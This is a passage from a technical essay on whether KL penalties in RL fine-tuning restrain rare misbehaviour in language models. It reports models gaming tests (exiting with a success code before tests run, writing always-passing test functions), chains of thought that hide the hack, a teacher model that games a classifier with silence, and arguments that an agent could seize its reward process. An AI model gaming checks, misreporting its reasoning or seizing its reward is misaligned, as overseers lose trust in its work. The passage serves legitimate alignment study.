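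Korbak and colleagues used this reading to argue that the penalty has a principled justification. Maximizing reward alone produces a model that always gives the same reply, even if the reward describes human preferences perfectly, while the Bayesian version preserves the variety of the original model. Some alignment researchers think this argument overvalues the prior. They argue that a system that makes decisions should usually take the best action rather than a random one, and that developers who want variety can reward it. They see the penalty mainly as a practical way to keep the model exploring and stop it from changing faster than the reward model can handle. Others answer that people may never be able to give reliable feedback on very complex tasks, in which case staying close to human text protects against mistakes in that feedback. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledged that their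 account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

### What happens to the old probabilities

If we divide the formula for a reply a by the formula for a reply b, Z cancels:

π\*(a)/π\*(b) = [ρ(a)/ρ(b)] × exp([r(a) − r(b)]/β)

When the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1, so the two replies keep their old probability ratio whatever the KL coefficient. An unusual solution that scores the same as an ordinary one therefore stays as rare relative to it as before training. This is the strongest mathematical support for the view that a KL penalty limits unusual behavior.

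GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, treat the same property as a defect because it keeps good but unusual answers rare. Their method raises the reward of each unusual good answer until all good answers are equally probable under the optimum. In their tests on language models and a model that designs molecules, it improved diversity without reducing quality. But if a hack can fool whatever decides which answers are good, the method would make that hack as probable as any one honest answer, so a developer who only wanted more varied output could unintentionally remove the protection.

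A small difference in reward can greatly change the ratio of two replies' probabilities. With a coefficient of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues give as an example of a low value, scoring 0.01 higher than another reply multiplies the ratio by about 22,000. A pass/fail checker limits the gap between two rewards to one point, but a learned reward model may have no such limit. If the model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not rare enough, they can make the penalty completely ineffective.

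The formula also implies that a reply with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, however large the reward. In practice this excludes almost nothing, because standard language models give every token at least a tiny probability.

With a pass/fail reward, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of every passing reply by the same factor. As β approaches zero, the probability of a failing reply goes to zero and the passing replies keep their relative proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls this limit the filtered model. It is the reference policy conditioned on success, and we could sample from it by drawing replies from the reference and discarding the failures. In one of the paper's examples, the reference gives five replies probabilities of 10, 22, 18, 25 and 25 percent, and only the first three pass. The filtered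 model gives those three 20, 44 and 36 percent. Of all the policies that always pass, the filtered model has the smallest KL divergence from the reference. Without a KL penalty, the RL objective scores it the same as a policy that always repeats one passing reply.

### When honest success is rare

Conditioning on success keeps a rare hack rare only if honest success is much more common. If the model that cheats on its tests once in a million attempts also solves the problem properly once in 100 attempts, then 100 million attempts would produce a million honest passes and 100 hacks. Once training has removed the failures, hacks would make up about 1 in 10,000 replies, which is 100 times the original rate but still rare.

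Now suppose the problem is so hard that the model solves it properly once in 100 million attempts. Those attempts would also produce 100 hacks. Hacks would then make up about 99 percent of passes, so the optimized policy would cheat almost every time.

The hack was equally improbable at the start of both cases, so we can't predict whether a behavior will stay rare from its low prior probability alone. We also have to compare that probability with the probability of earning the reward in other ways. When developers move on to harder problems, honest attempts succeed less often, and the hack's share of the passes grows unless the hack becomes harder at the same pace. If a test is faulty and no correct program can pass it, all the passes come from hacks.

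Real training may end somewhere else, because an act that rare may never turn up among the model's attempts, leaving RL nothing to reinforce. The network may also be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of three, that pass if the first token matches the last. In the policy being trained, each token depends only on the one before it, so the last token can't be chosen to match the first. The filtered model would spread its probability over all nine passing sequences. With β at 0.2, the trained policy put 97 percent of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and with β at 0.1 it put 97 percent on just one of them. A policy with the same limitation could have come much closer to the filtered model, but the objective gave more weight to a high pass rate than to variety.

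Large language models are far more flexible than this toy model, so it is hard to say how strongly the effect applies to them. The effect could favor some hacks, because a trick that works the same way on every problem may be easier to produce reliably than honest solutions that differ from problem to problem. The trick's share could then rise above what conditioning predicts.

### How strong the coefficient has to be

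The coefficient β matters most when the hack is the only way to earn any reward. If the hack earns a reward of 1 and every other reply earns 0, the formula multiplies the odds of the hack by exp(1/β). With β at 1, the multiplier is about 2.7, so a one-in-a-million hack appears fewer than three times in a million replies. With β at 0.04, the multiplier is about 7 × 10¹⁰, and the odds go from a million to one against the hack to about 72,000 to one in favor. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) reports that 0.04 was the default in TRL, Hugging Face's training library.

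Keeping this hack below 1 percent requires a coefficient above about 0.11. As the coefficient falls, the hack quickly goes from rare to dominant because the coefficient is in an exponent. The optimized policy uses the hack 0.9 percent of the time at a coefficient of 0.11 and 99.8 percent of the time at 0.05.

A KL coefficient (β) of 0.04 can be strict in one training run and lax in another, depending on the reward scale and how often the starting policy already succeeds. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. By Dymetman's calculation, a target pass rate of 90 percent requires a β of 0.23 if the reference policy passes 10 percent of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time.

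All these figures use the reward and the divergence for the whole reply. If a developer divided only the divergence by the number of tokens, the penalty on a 1,000-token reply would be a thousand times weaker. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that scores each attempt against the others in its group, does average over tokens, but it averages the reward as well as the penalty. In the objective given in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), GRPO adds up the reward and penalty terms over all the tokens in a reply and divides the sum by the reply's length. This shrinks both terms by the same factor, so it does not weaken the penalty relative to the reward within a reply. When replies differ in length, a token in a 100-token reply counts ten times as much as a token in a 1,000-token reply, for both the reward and the penalty.

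### The penalty that GRPO applies

GRPO departs more seriously from the textbook formula. It estimates the divergence from sampled replies with the expression ln(π/ρ) + ρ/π − 1, which equals KL(π ‖ ρ) on average, and then adjusts the policy in the direction that reduces this estimate. Tang and Munos (2025) showed in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that this is the wrong direction, because the calculation ignores that changing the policy also changes which replies are sampled. For a single choice, it instead reduces KL(ρ ‖ π), with the two policies swapped. They call its regularizing effect "completely incidental" because it comes from a term meant to make the estimate less noisy.

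The swap matters for rare behavior because it caps the penalty's resistance. The intended penalty's resistance to a reply grows with ln(π/ρ). For a hack that has risen from one in a million to one in two, it is about 13β, and it is higher for rarer hacks. The swapped penalty's resistance is β(1 − ρ/π), which never exceeds β. Suppose again that only the hack earns a reward, and let p be the hack's probability under the current policy. The hack's reward exceeds the average reward by 1 − p, so the hack keeps becoming more likely until 1 − p falls to about β. For any β below 1, a sufficiently rare hack ends up with a probability of about 1 − β, no matter how rare it was at the start.

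GRPO also divides each reward's distance from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Vojnovic and Yun observe that this weakens the penalty further as a policy settles on one answer, because the rewards then vary less. For a question with two possible answers and very large groups, they prove that the better-rewarded answer ends up with probability at least 1/(1 + β²). This bound holds however rare that answer was in the reference policy, as long as its probability was above zero.

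The table applies these results to the one-in-a-million hack when nothing else earns a reward.

| Coefficient β | Intended penalty | Swapped penalty | Swapped penalty, rewards divided by their spread, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.0007% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.11 | 0.9% | 89% | 99% |
| 0.04 | 99.999% | 96% | 99.8% |

At the old TRL default, the hack wins under all three versions. A stronger coefficient of 0.11 holds the hack below 1 percent under the intended penalty, but the swapped penalty needs about 0.99, and the version with divided rewards needs about 10. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a similar result for any number of competing strategies under the swapped penalty. If the best strategy beats every other by a margin Δ, the others have a combined probability of at most β/Δ.

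GRPO still applies the same multiplier to equally rewarded replies, so the earlier comparison with honest success holds. The last column also assumes groups large enough to contain the hack. A group of ordinary size will almost never include a one-in-a-million reply, and when all the rewards in a group are equal, they contribute no gradient.

Tang and Munos note that the divergence over a sequence is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, and that an early token affects the later ones. Many implementations, however, penalize each token only for its own divergence. If an agent's first command is only slightly unusual but leads to a series of very unusual ones, these implementations don't count the later divergence against the first command. The full penalty would, which would help discourage the agent from starting down that path. The formulas behind the table treat a reply as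 a single choice, so they are only a guide for long replies.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested several versions of the penalty by training models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward, the usual approach in RLHF, gives the correct gradient for the whole-reply penalty when models train on their own fresh outputs. In the experiments, it also produced better results on mathematics and on science questions outside the training domain. Putting the same log-ratio directly into the training loss adds noise to the gradient but has no effect on average, and some of those runs became unstable. Training with GRPO's version was stable despite its biased gradient. Two developers could therefore report the same β when only one has a working penalty.

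### What a cap on divergence allows

We can also ask how common a behavior could become if the total divergence stays below some limit. This needs no assumptions about the reward or the training algorithm. Let q be the probability of the hack under the reference policy and p its probability under the trained one. Split the sum in the definition of KL(π ‖ ρ) into replies that contain the hack and replies that don't. The first part equals p ln(p/q), plus p times the divergence between the ways the two policies choose among hacks. That extra divergence can't be negative, so the first part is at least p ln(p/q). The same reasoning applies to the replies without the hack, and together they give

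KL(π ‖ ρ) ≥ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln [(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

Dymetman derives the same expression as the smallest divergence a policy needs to reach a given pass rate. A policy attains this minimum if it keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities among the passing replies and among the failing ones, so a tighter bound would require knowing more about the policy.

| Cap on total divergence | Highest possible rate, if the behavior was one in a million | Highest possible rate, if it was one in a trillion |
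|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.16% | 0.05% |
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 39% |

The Ziegler team's cheerful text continuations, with their divergence of 10 nats, belong in the last row. A behavior that originally appeared in one in a million outputs could have appeared in three quarters of them without exceeding that divergence. If the behavior had started out a million times rarer, its maximum share would fall only by about half, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the behavior's original probability. Limiting the KL divergence limits the average logarithm of how much more likely replies become, while quantilizers, an alternative design, directly limit how many times more likely any behavior can become.

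A cap on KL divergence small enough to exclude the hack would also prevent most useful learning. Keeping a one-in-a-million hack below 1 percent with certainty requires a cap of about 0.08 nats. Raising honest success on a problem from 1 percent to 90 percent requires at least 3.8 nats, and a cap that large would let the hack reach about 32 percent.

The hack may stay far below that rate, because the bound covers the worst policy within the limit, while the reward determines which policy training favors. If honest solutions earn the same reward as the hack and start at 1 percent, the penalized optimum keeps the hack below about 1 in 10,000. A small divergence therefore supports the case for the brake only when combined with some account of what the reward favors.

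Averaging the divergence over many prompts weakens the guarantee further. A policy that always performs an act with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model has a divergence of 13.8 nats on that prompt. If it did this on one prompt in a hundred and left its behavior on the others unchanged, its average divergence would be only 0.14 nats.

### Total and per-token divergence

Dividing the divergence by the number of tokens can make a large change look negligible. A divergence of 0.01 nats is roughly the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57 percent of the time. If each token in a 1,000-token reply diverges from the reference by that much, the total is 10 nats, which is enough to reach the 76 percent in the table.

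A general change of style and a single drastic decision can also produce the same per-token figure. Over a 1,000-token reply, a model that has become slightly wordier throughout might diverge from the reference by an average of 0.014 nats per token, or about 14 nats in total. A model would diverge by the same amount if it matched the reference at every token except one, where it always made a choice the reference would make once in a million times. The problem grows with the length of the task, since an agent that writes 100,000 tokens could make that one choice in every run with an average divergence of only 0.00014 nats per token.

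## Can a model act strangely while diverging little?

The argument's third premise is that a model near its reference policy rarely does what the reference almost never does. The bound on event probabilities allows exceptions, but it doesn't show whether real training would produce them. One reason to expect them, raised as an objection on LessWrong, is that the KL penalty keeps a model's sentences natural but does little to constrain its long-term plans.

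### Ordinary sentences that lead to a hack

The objection is too strong if taken literally, because the divergence over a whole reply depends on the agent's plan as well as its wording. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions on the way to cheating on a software test. It opens the test file, notices that the file checks only three inputs, decides to deal with those inputs first, and so on. If the reference policy takes each step half the time, it completes the whole path on average once in 1,024 attempts. A policy that always completes the path diverges from the reference by ten times ln 2, or about 6.9 nats.

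The KL penalty depends only on how improbable the text is under the reference model, not on what it leads to. If the reference model takes each of ten steps with 90% probability, a model that always takes all ten has a KL divergence of only about 1.1 nats. The penalty is the same whether those steps produce a working program or a forged test result.

The same arithmetic also limits the objection. If an act has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model, a policy that always ends up performing it diverges from the reference by at least 13.8 nats, no matter how it gets there or how natural its prose is. If a chain of fluent reasoning reliably leads to the act with less divergence than that, the act was more likely than one in a million under the reference. The objection therefore matters when the reference model gives strange plans more probability than human behavior would justify.

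Researchers at AISI have seen ordinary reasoning and hacking together. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom reported RL runs on four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models attempted programming-contest problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 percent of them. The system prompt described three ways to fool the tests, such as ending the program with a success code before any test ran, and told the models not to use them. The team tried KL coefficients of 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and every model learned to hack with most of these values. In further runs with coefficients up to 0.1, one model learned the hacks faster when the coefficient was lower.

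In June, Golechha, Black and Bloom followed up on something odd in the chains of thought by training Olmo 3 32B with and without a KL penalty, using three random seeds. The model learned to hack in every run. With the penalty, it was more likely to work through an honest algorithm in its reasoning and then submit a hack. Without the penalty, its reasoning usually matched what it did. A second model, Qwen 2.5 32B, often failed to mention its hacks even without a penalty, and adding one raised the mismatch rate to nearly 100 percent.

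Golechha and colleagues suggest that these hacks are simple enough for a model to produce without reasoning first. If so, the penalty can push the reasoning back toward ordinary problem-solving without lowering the reward. Their measurements fit this account, because the chain of thought diverged less from the reference model when it didn't match the answer. Applying the penalty only to the final code roughly halved the mismatch. In these runs, the penalty made the model's written reasoning more ordinary, but the model kept cheating, much as the LessWrong objection would predict.

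The runs provide less evidence about rare behavior. The prompt had explained the hacks, so they were not obscure, and the KL penalty was weak. Passing the tests earned four points. Under the textbook formula, a four-point advantage at a coefficient of 0.02 multiplies a reply's odds by e²⁰⁰, which would outweigh almost any initial rarity. The team also used GRPO's version of the penalty, which discourages rare behavior less than the intended penalty does.

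Stronger penalties have had mixed results. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on another language model's verdicts, with penalty coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by a larger judge model, was similar at every setting. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a heavier penalty suppressed a hack in which the model wrote its own test function that always passed. But accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's, so the penalty had also prevented most of the useful learning.

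A KL penalty can preserve hacking that training would have reduced. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training made hacks rarer among passing answers than in the base model. Raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 restored the base model's mix of hacks and honest answers, and accuracy fell from 97.8 to 82.1 percent. Staying close to the base model helps only if the base model's mix is better than the one training would otherwise produce.

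### What an imitator can't rule out

A base model learns what people did in the situations its training text covers. In a new situation it has to guess what they would do, and a careful guess leaves some probability on things they would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argued in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that RL can find these acts and amplify them.

Suppose an imitator is trained on years of records of an honest cashier, and the power never failed during a shift. The records fit the hypothesis that the cashier is always honest just as well as the hypothesis that the cashier is honest until the first blackout and then empties the till. The imitator gives the second hypothesis less weight because it is more complicated. If that weight is 1 in 1,000, a policy that always empties the till in a blackout diverges from the imitator by at most 6.9 nats, but its divergence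 from the real cashier is infinite if the cashier would never do this.

A model can act strangely while diverging little from an imitator of a person, because a small divergence from the imitator doesn't guarantee a small divergence from the person. Pretraining makes KL(person ‖ imitator) small. This penalizes the imitator heavily for giving too little probability to what people do, but only slightly for giving some probability to what they never do. If a person never takes an action and the imitator takes it 1 percent of the time, the person's divergence from the imitator can be only about 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly then has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person. KL divergence differs in this way from an ordinary distance, under which two points close to a third must be close to each other.

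Cohen and colleagues proved a general result for an idealized imitator based on Solomonoff induction. The imitator considers every hypothesis a computer program can express, and a hypothesis whose program is n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. The imitator updates these weights by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives and predicts with the weighted average of all the hypotheses. The complexity K of something is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

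Let h be the history so far, ξ the imitator and U a utility function that scores complete histories from 0 to 1. Let V\* be the highest expected utility that any policy could reach from h, according to the imitator's own predictions of how the world will respond. Theorem 1 applies when some event E has just occurred for the first time. For any target v below V\*, there is a policy π that achieves more than v and satisfies

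KL(π ‖ ξ) < [K(U) + K(E) + K(v ξ(h)) + d] × ln 2

Here ξ(h) is the probability the imitator assigned to the history, and d is a constant. The divergence is the total over the rest of the agent's run, for whichever observations make it largest. The published statement divides by log 2 instead of multiplying by it, which gives a looser bound, but the proof supports the tighter one given here.

A policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward can stay close to the imitator if its goal and the new event are both simple to describe. The bound doesn't depend on how safely the imitated people behave.

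The proof works like the cashier example. To any of the imitator's hypotheses, we can add an instruction to switch to a policy that achieves more than v once E has happened. The program for that policy searches until it finds one good enough. It needs the number v ξ(h) for the stopping condition, which accounts for the third term. The altered program is at most Δ bits longer than the original, where Δ is the sum in the square brackets, so its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.

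Until E happens, the original and altered programs make identical predictions, so no evidence can change the ratio of their weights. Every hypothesis has an altered version, and together these versions hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. After E, they all follow the high-reward policy, so the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that this policy gives it. The natural log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the imitator's is therefore at most Δ ln 2, and so is its average, the KL divergence.

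The policy incurs this divergence only once, however long it goes on pursuing reward. It can also imitate the base policy until something new happens, which adds no KL divergence and leaves all the divergence it is allowed for that moment. The proof limits the probability ratio for every sequence as well as on average, so a rule that capped how many times more likely any behavior could become would exclude the policy only if the cap were below 2^Δ.

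The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound, even though more data should teach the imitator more about the person. More data matters only because more of the simple events will already have occurred, so the next unprecedented one is likely to be more complicated. Cohen and colleagues proved that this effect is extremely weak. The complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

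The proof by Cohen and colleagues uses the arrival of a new time step as its unprecedented event. Some enormous numbers, such as ten to the power of a trillion, have very short descriptions, so however long the imitator has been learning, some later time step is easy to describe. That time step may come long after any agent has stopped operating, so this result alone doesn't show that a simple new event will occur soon enough to matter. They also offer a more practical comparison with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

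The theorem's practical importance depends partly on the size of Δ. Cohen and colleagues call the constant d small because it covers only the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional instructions. But even a hundred characters of ordinary program text take up 800 bits, or about 555 nats, far more than the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for cheerful text. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens and diverges by 0.01 nats on each, however, has a total divergence of 1,000 nats, so the theorem is more worrying for long-running agents than for chatbots that write short replies.

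The theorem also shows only that such a policy exists. RL would still have to find it, and the policy is dangerous only if getting near-maximal reward requires doing something bad. Cohen and colleagues argue that taking control of the process that provides reward could be the only way for an agent to secure near-maximal reward permanently, and that a capable enough agent would recognize this.

No real model is an ideal imitator, and Solomonoff induction can't be computed exactly. Cohen and colleagues respond that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should make us wary as real systems become more careful and open-minded. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is unsure. A real language model might be less open-minded in a useful way. If it learned that honest people stay honest in unfamiliar situations,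 it could give the blackout hypothesis far less weight than the ideal imitator does.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in a real language model by setting up a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher with RL, starting from the base model Mixtral 8x7B. The unmodified base model wrote the student's lines and served as the reference policy. A sentiment classifier scored each of the student's replies from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the teacher received that score as its reward. The episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

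The team first tried a fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a coefficient that worked. Once the teacher discovered a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. A penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the teacher from learning much. The team therefore built a hard KL budget into the teacher's network. The network took the base model's activations as input, adjusted its next-token probabilities, and set how much of the remaining budget to use on each token. The budget for a whole episode started at zero and rose during training to 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

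With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Empty turns use few tokens, so the teacher could collect many of these scores before the transcript filled up. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more turns. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to change the spacing or ensure that replies were empty, but the teacher still used almost all of it to move toward silence, with moderate success.

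Most of the KL divergence came in the first few replies. After several empty turns, the base model also predicted more of them, so continuing added very little divergence. This resembles the policy in the proof of Theorem 1, which incurs a one-time divergence when it switches to a simple behavior.

A KL divergence of 10 nats from the base model is enough for a model to always show a behavior that the base model shows once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues thought it implausible that a teacher would repeatedly respond with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even one of 22,000 real teaching conversations. They concluded that the trained teacher was probably further from human teachers than from the base model. They didn't count such conversations, so their estimate of how rare they are in the training text is a guess.

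Cohen and colleagues then retrained the teachers on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total KL budgets. Although this halved the average divergence allowed per token, the proportion of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and increased with a budget of 20. More of each conversation now came after the switch to silence. They advise developers to consider total divergence instead of divergence per token.

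In a further test, GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the teacher that had diverged less from the base model, and it rated that teacher's behavior as more complex and unpredictable.

| Teachers compared | Higher-budget or trained teacher judged better | Higher-budget or trained teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat budget against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
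| 10-nat budget against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat budget against 10-nat budget | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The 95 percent margins of error ranged from 2.2 to 5.1 percentage points, but they don't make up for the small number of training runs. The team trained three teachers with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, then discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. The results therefore cover only runs in which optimization succeeded. A different task or classifier might also have rewarded something less strange.

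Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. They assume that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because a short program can search for them. Silence was probably the best strategy in the experiment, but it would be simple whether or not it earned any reward. The conversations also had no obvious equivalent of the unprecedented event in the theorem.

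The result could also come from language models' tendency to continue patterns in the text they are given. A few empty turns may have made further silence likely even if the model had a good idea of how teachers behave. Under either explanation, a reference model trained on human text imposed only a small KL penalty for entering a pattern that human teachers would almost never produce, and RL reinforced it because it increased reward.

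### When extreme rewards cost almost nothing

The silent teacher used nearly all the divergence it was allowed. But *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that under some reward functions, a policy can get enormous rewards with almost no divergence.

The reward is U = V + X, where V is the true utility of an output and X is the error in the reward model. The result depends on how quickly very high rewards become rare under the reference policy. The reward distribution is light-tailed if the probability of exceeding a reward t falls at least as fast as some exponential function of t, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than any exponential.

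Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t² for every t above 1. The average reward is then 2, and one reply in a million scores above 1,000. Now raise the chance of scoring above 1,000 to 1 percent, and keep the relative probabilities of the replies above and below that line unchanged. The divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats

Replies that score above 1,000 average 2,000, so the overall average reward rises from 2 to about 22. The same gain takes even less divergence when it comes from rarer, larger rewards. One reply in a trillion scores above 1 million. Raising that chance to 1 in 100,000 also adds about 20 to the average, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats.

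Raising the average reward this way requires far more KL divergence when the reward is light-tailed. If the chance of scoring above t is e^(−t), raising the chance of exceeding 1,000 to 1 percent takes about 9.9 nats and adds only 10 to the average.

Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed distribution, there is another whose mean is as high as you like and whose divergence from the original is as close to zero as you like. They extended this to language models, where a policy adds one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. The policy's average reward can rise very high while its true utility stays about the same, because nearly all its outputs are unchanged and the gain comes from a few outputs with huge errors in their reward. This is called "catastrophic Goodhart," after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once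 it becomes a target.

Those few outputs are what matter for the third premise. In the first example, 99 percent of replies are distributed almost exactly as before, and a developer who saw a divergence of 0.08 nats might conclude that training had barely changed the model. But if the high-scoring replies were harmful, they would now appear in one in a hundred conversations instead of one in a million.

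The theorem doesn't imply that RL will find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, the reward and the divergence would more likely both keep growing, which might still produce high true utility. They worry more about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Once the reward is very large, a policy at that divergence may gain more by making its hacks more extreme than by keeping its other answers good.

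Their results for light-tailed errors are more favorable to the KL penalty. If rewards are light-tailed, a limit on divergence also limits the average reward, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. If the error and true utility are also independent and both light-tailed, and true utility has no upper limit, then the best policy under the penalty reaches higher and higher true utility as the coefficient approaches zero and optimization gets stronger, despite the errors in the reward.

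Real reward models probably don't meet the independence condition. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve and the reward model makes mistakes only on answers within one standard deviation of the average. These errors average zero at every level of quality, but they can be large, and extremely high scores come almost entirely from middling answers that the model overrates. Selecting for ever higher scores would never get beyond middling quality. This dependence between error and quality could explain why other researchers have seen true quality fall under heavy optimization even when the reward looked light-tailed.

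Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies in practice using two openly available reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model with the larger one. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but its scores on the chat model's replies, which are closer to the text it would score in RLHF, were roughly normal.

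Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also used an automated search for strings that the larger reward model would score highly. The strings it found were extremely improbable under the chat model. A policy that used the best one in 1 percent of its replies would diverge by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, whereas in the heavy-tailed example a policy could gain a lot of reward while diverging little. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings and could have missed better ones.

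Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe common reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They therefore created heavy tails by raising the scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which preserves the answers' order but stretches the extremes. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these scores with a KL penalty and evaluated the results with a stronger reward model. As the policy diverged, the training reward generally kept rising, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed.

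We would expect this result from the theory, but the change in scale may also have contributed. A score of 3 raised to the eighth power becomes 6,561, so a fixed penalty can be much smaller relative to the reward. Some of the collapse may have come from this weaker effective penalty rather than the shape of the tail.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack a reward model, and heavy tails appeared without any change to the scores. The target reward again kept rising while a separate reward model's score rose and then fell. The attack was artificial because the team passed the policy's token numbers to a reward model with a different vocabulary, which therefore read different text from what the policy had written. In both experiments, a penalty that weighs large probability ratios more heavily kept the two scores better aligned.

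Pass/fail rewards avoid catastrophic Goodhart because no output can score above 1. When every reward lies between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.08 nats can raise the average by at most about 0.2, compared with 20 in the heavy-tailed example. Capping rewards can introduce other errors, as Kwa and colleagues point out. If a trading agent's rewards are capped, the size of its biggest gains and losses doesn't affect its reward. A cap also doesn't prevent strange behavior at moderate divergence. The silent teacher never received more than one point for a reply, and it stayed silent for half a point each time because that let it collect so many half points.

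## Why does reinforcement learning stay near the base model without a penalty?

RL can keep a policy near its starting point even without a KL penalty, because it learns from the model's own attempts. A plan that the model never tries earns no reward, however large that reward would have been. This makes it hard for training to find unusual solutions, whether good or bad, though sampling more attempts makes it easier.

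### What one training step can reinforce

In one step of GRPO with no KL penalty, the model might make eight attempts at a programming problem. A test suite scores each attempt 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score to get that attempt's advantage. The larger the advantage, the more training raises that attempt's probability, and a negative advantage lowers it.

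If one of the eight attempts passes, the average score is 0.125, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure has an advantage of −0.125. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

Suppose one of the eight attempts passes by cheating. If the other seven fail, the hack's advantage is 0.875. If six honest attempts also pass and one fails, the average reward rises to 0.875, and the hack's advantage drops to 0.125, the same as each honest success. If all seven honest attempts pass, the hack's advantage is zero. RL therefore reinforces a hack most strongly on problems the model can't solve honestly, and not at all on problems it always solves.

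A hack also has to appear in the model's samples before RL can reinforce it. If a hack appears once in a million samples, a group of eight has only about a 1 in 125,000 chance of containing it. Experiments have to determine how often a rare success must appear before RL learns from it.

### When to give up on a key

Researchers rarely know how probable a behavior was under a real base model, so *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) uses a small artificial world in which the probability can be set. The models played text games in which an obstacle, such as a locked chest, blocks the way out of a room. Two tools lie beside it, such as a key and a hammer. Normally the key works four times in five and the hammer does nothing. In a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. A failed attempt with the key gives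 the same message in both cases, so the player can't tell a changed lock from bad luck.

Suppose the lock has changed in 5 percent of games. After the key has failed k times, Bayes' rule puts the probability of a changed lock at

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ)

This probability is 21 percent after one failure and 57 percent after two. If the player has time for only one more try, the hammer is the better choice once the probability exceeds about 44 percent. The best strategy is therefore to try the key twice and then use the hammer.

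The team trained small language models from scratch on 9 million of these games, all played by a script that switched to the hammer with the probabilities given by Bayes' rule. The models learned to match those probabilities almost exactly. The team then trained them with GRPO, with no KL penalty and a reward only for escaping the room within a time limit. The hammer's probability after two failures rose from 56 to 77 percent, and after a single failure, when switching is premature, it fell from 22 to 10 percent. RL moved the models toward the better choice in both situations, even though the key wins most games and RL might have been expected to strengthen the habit of using it.

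The result changed when the right switch was rare in the training games. To make it rare, the team had the scripted player keep trying the key in most games until it had failed four times, which was too late to win under the time limit used in RL. When the player made the right switch in 1 of every 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 RL runs learned to switch at each group size (4 and 16 attempts). When it did so in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned to switch. In those runs, RL also cut the small initial probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half, because it kept rewarding the key.

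Most runs either learned the switch completely or didn't learn it at all. Of the 210 runs in this experiment, 53 learned to switch for all nine kinds of obstacle in the tests, 138 for none, and 19 for some. Two runs with the same settings could end at opposite extremes.

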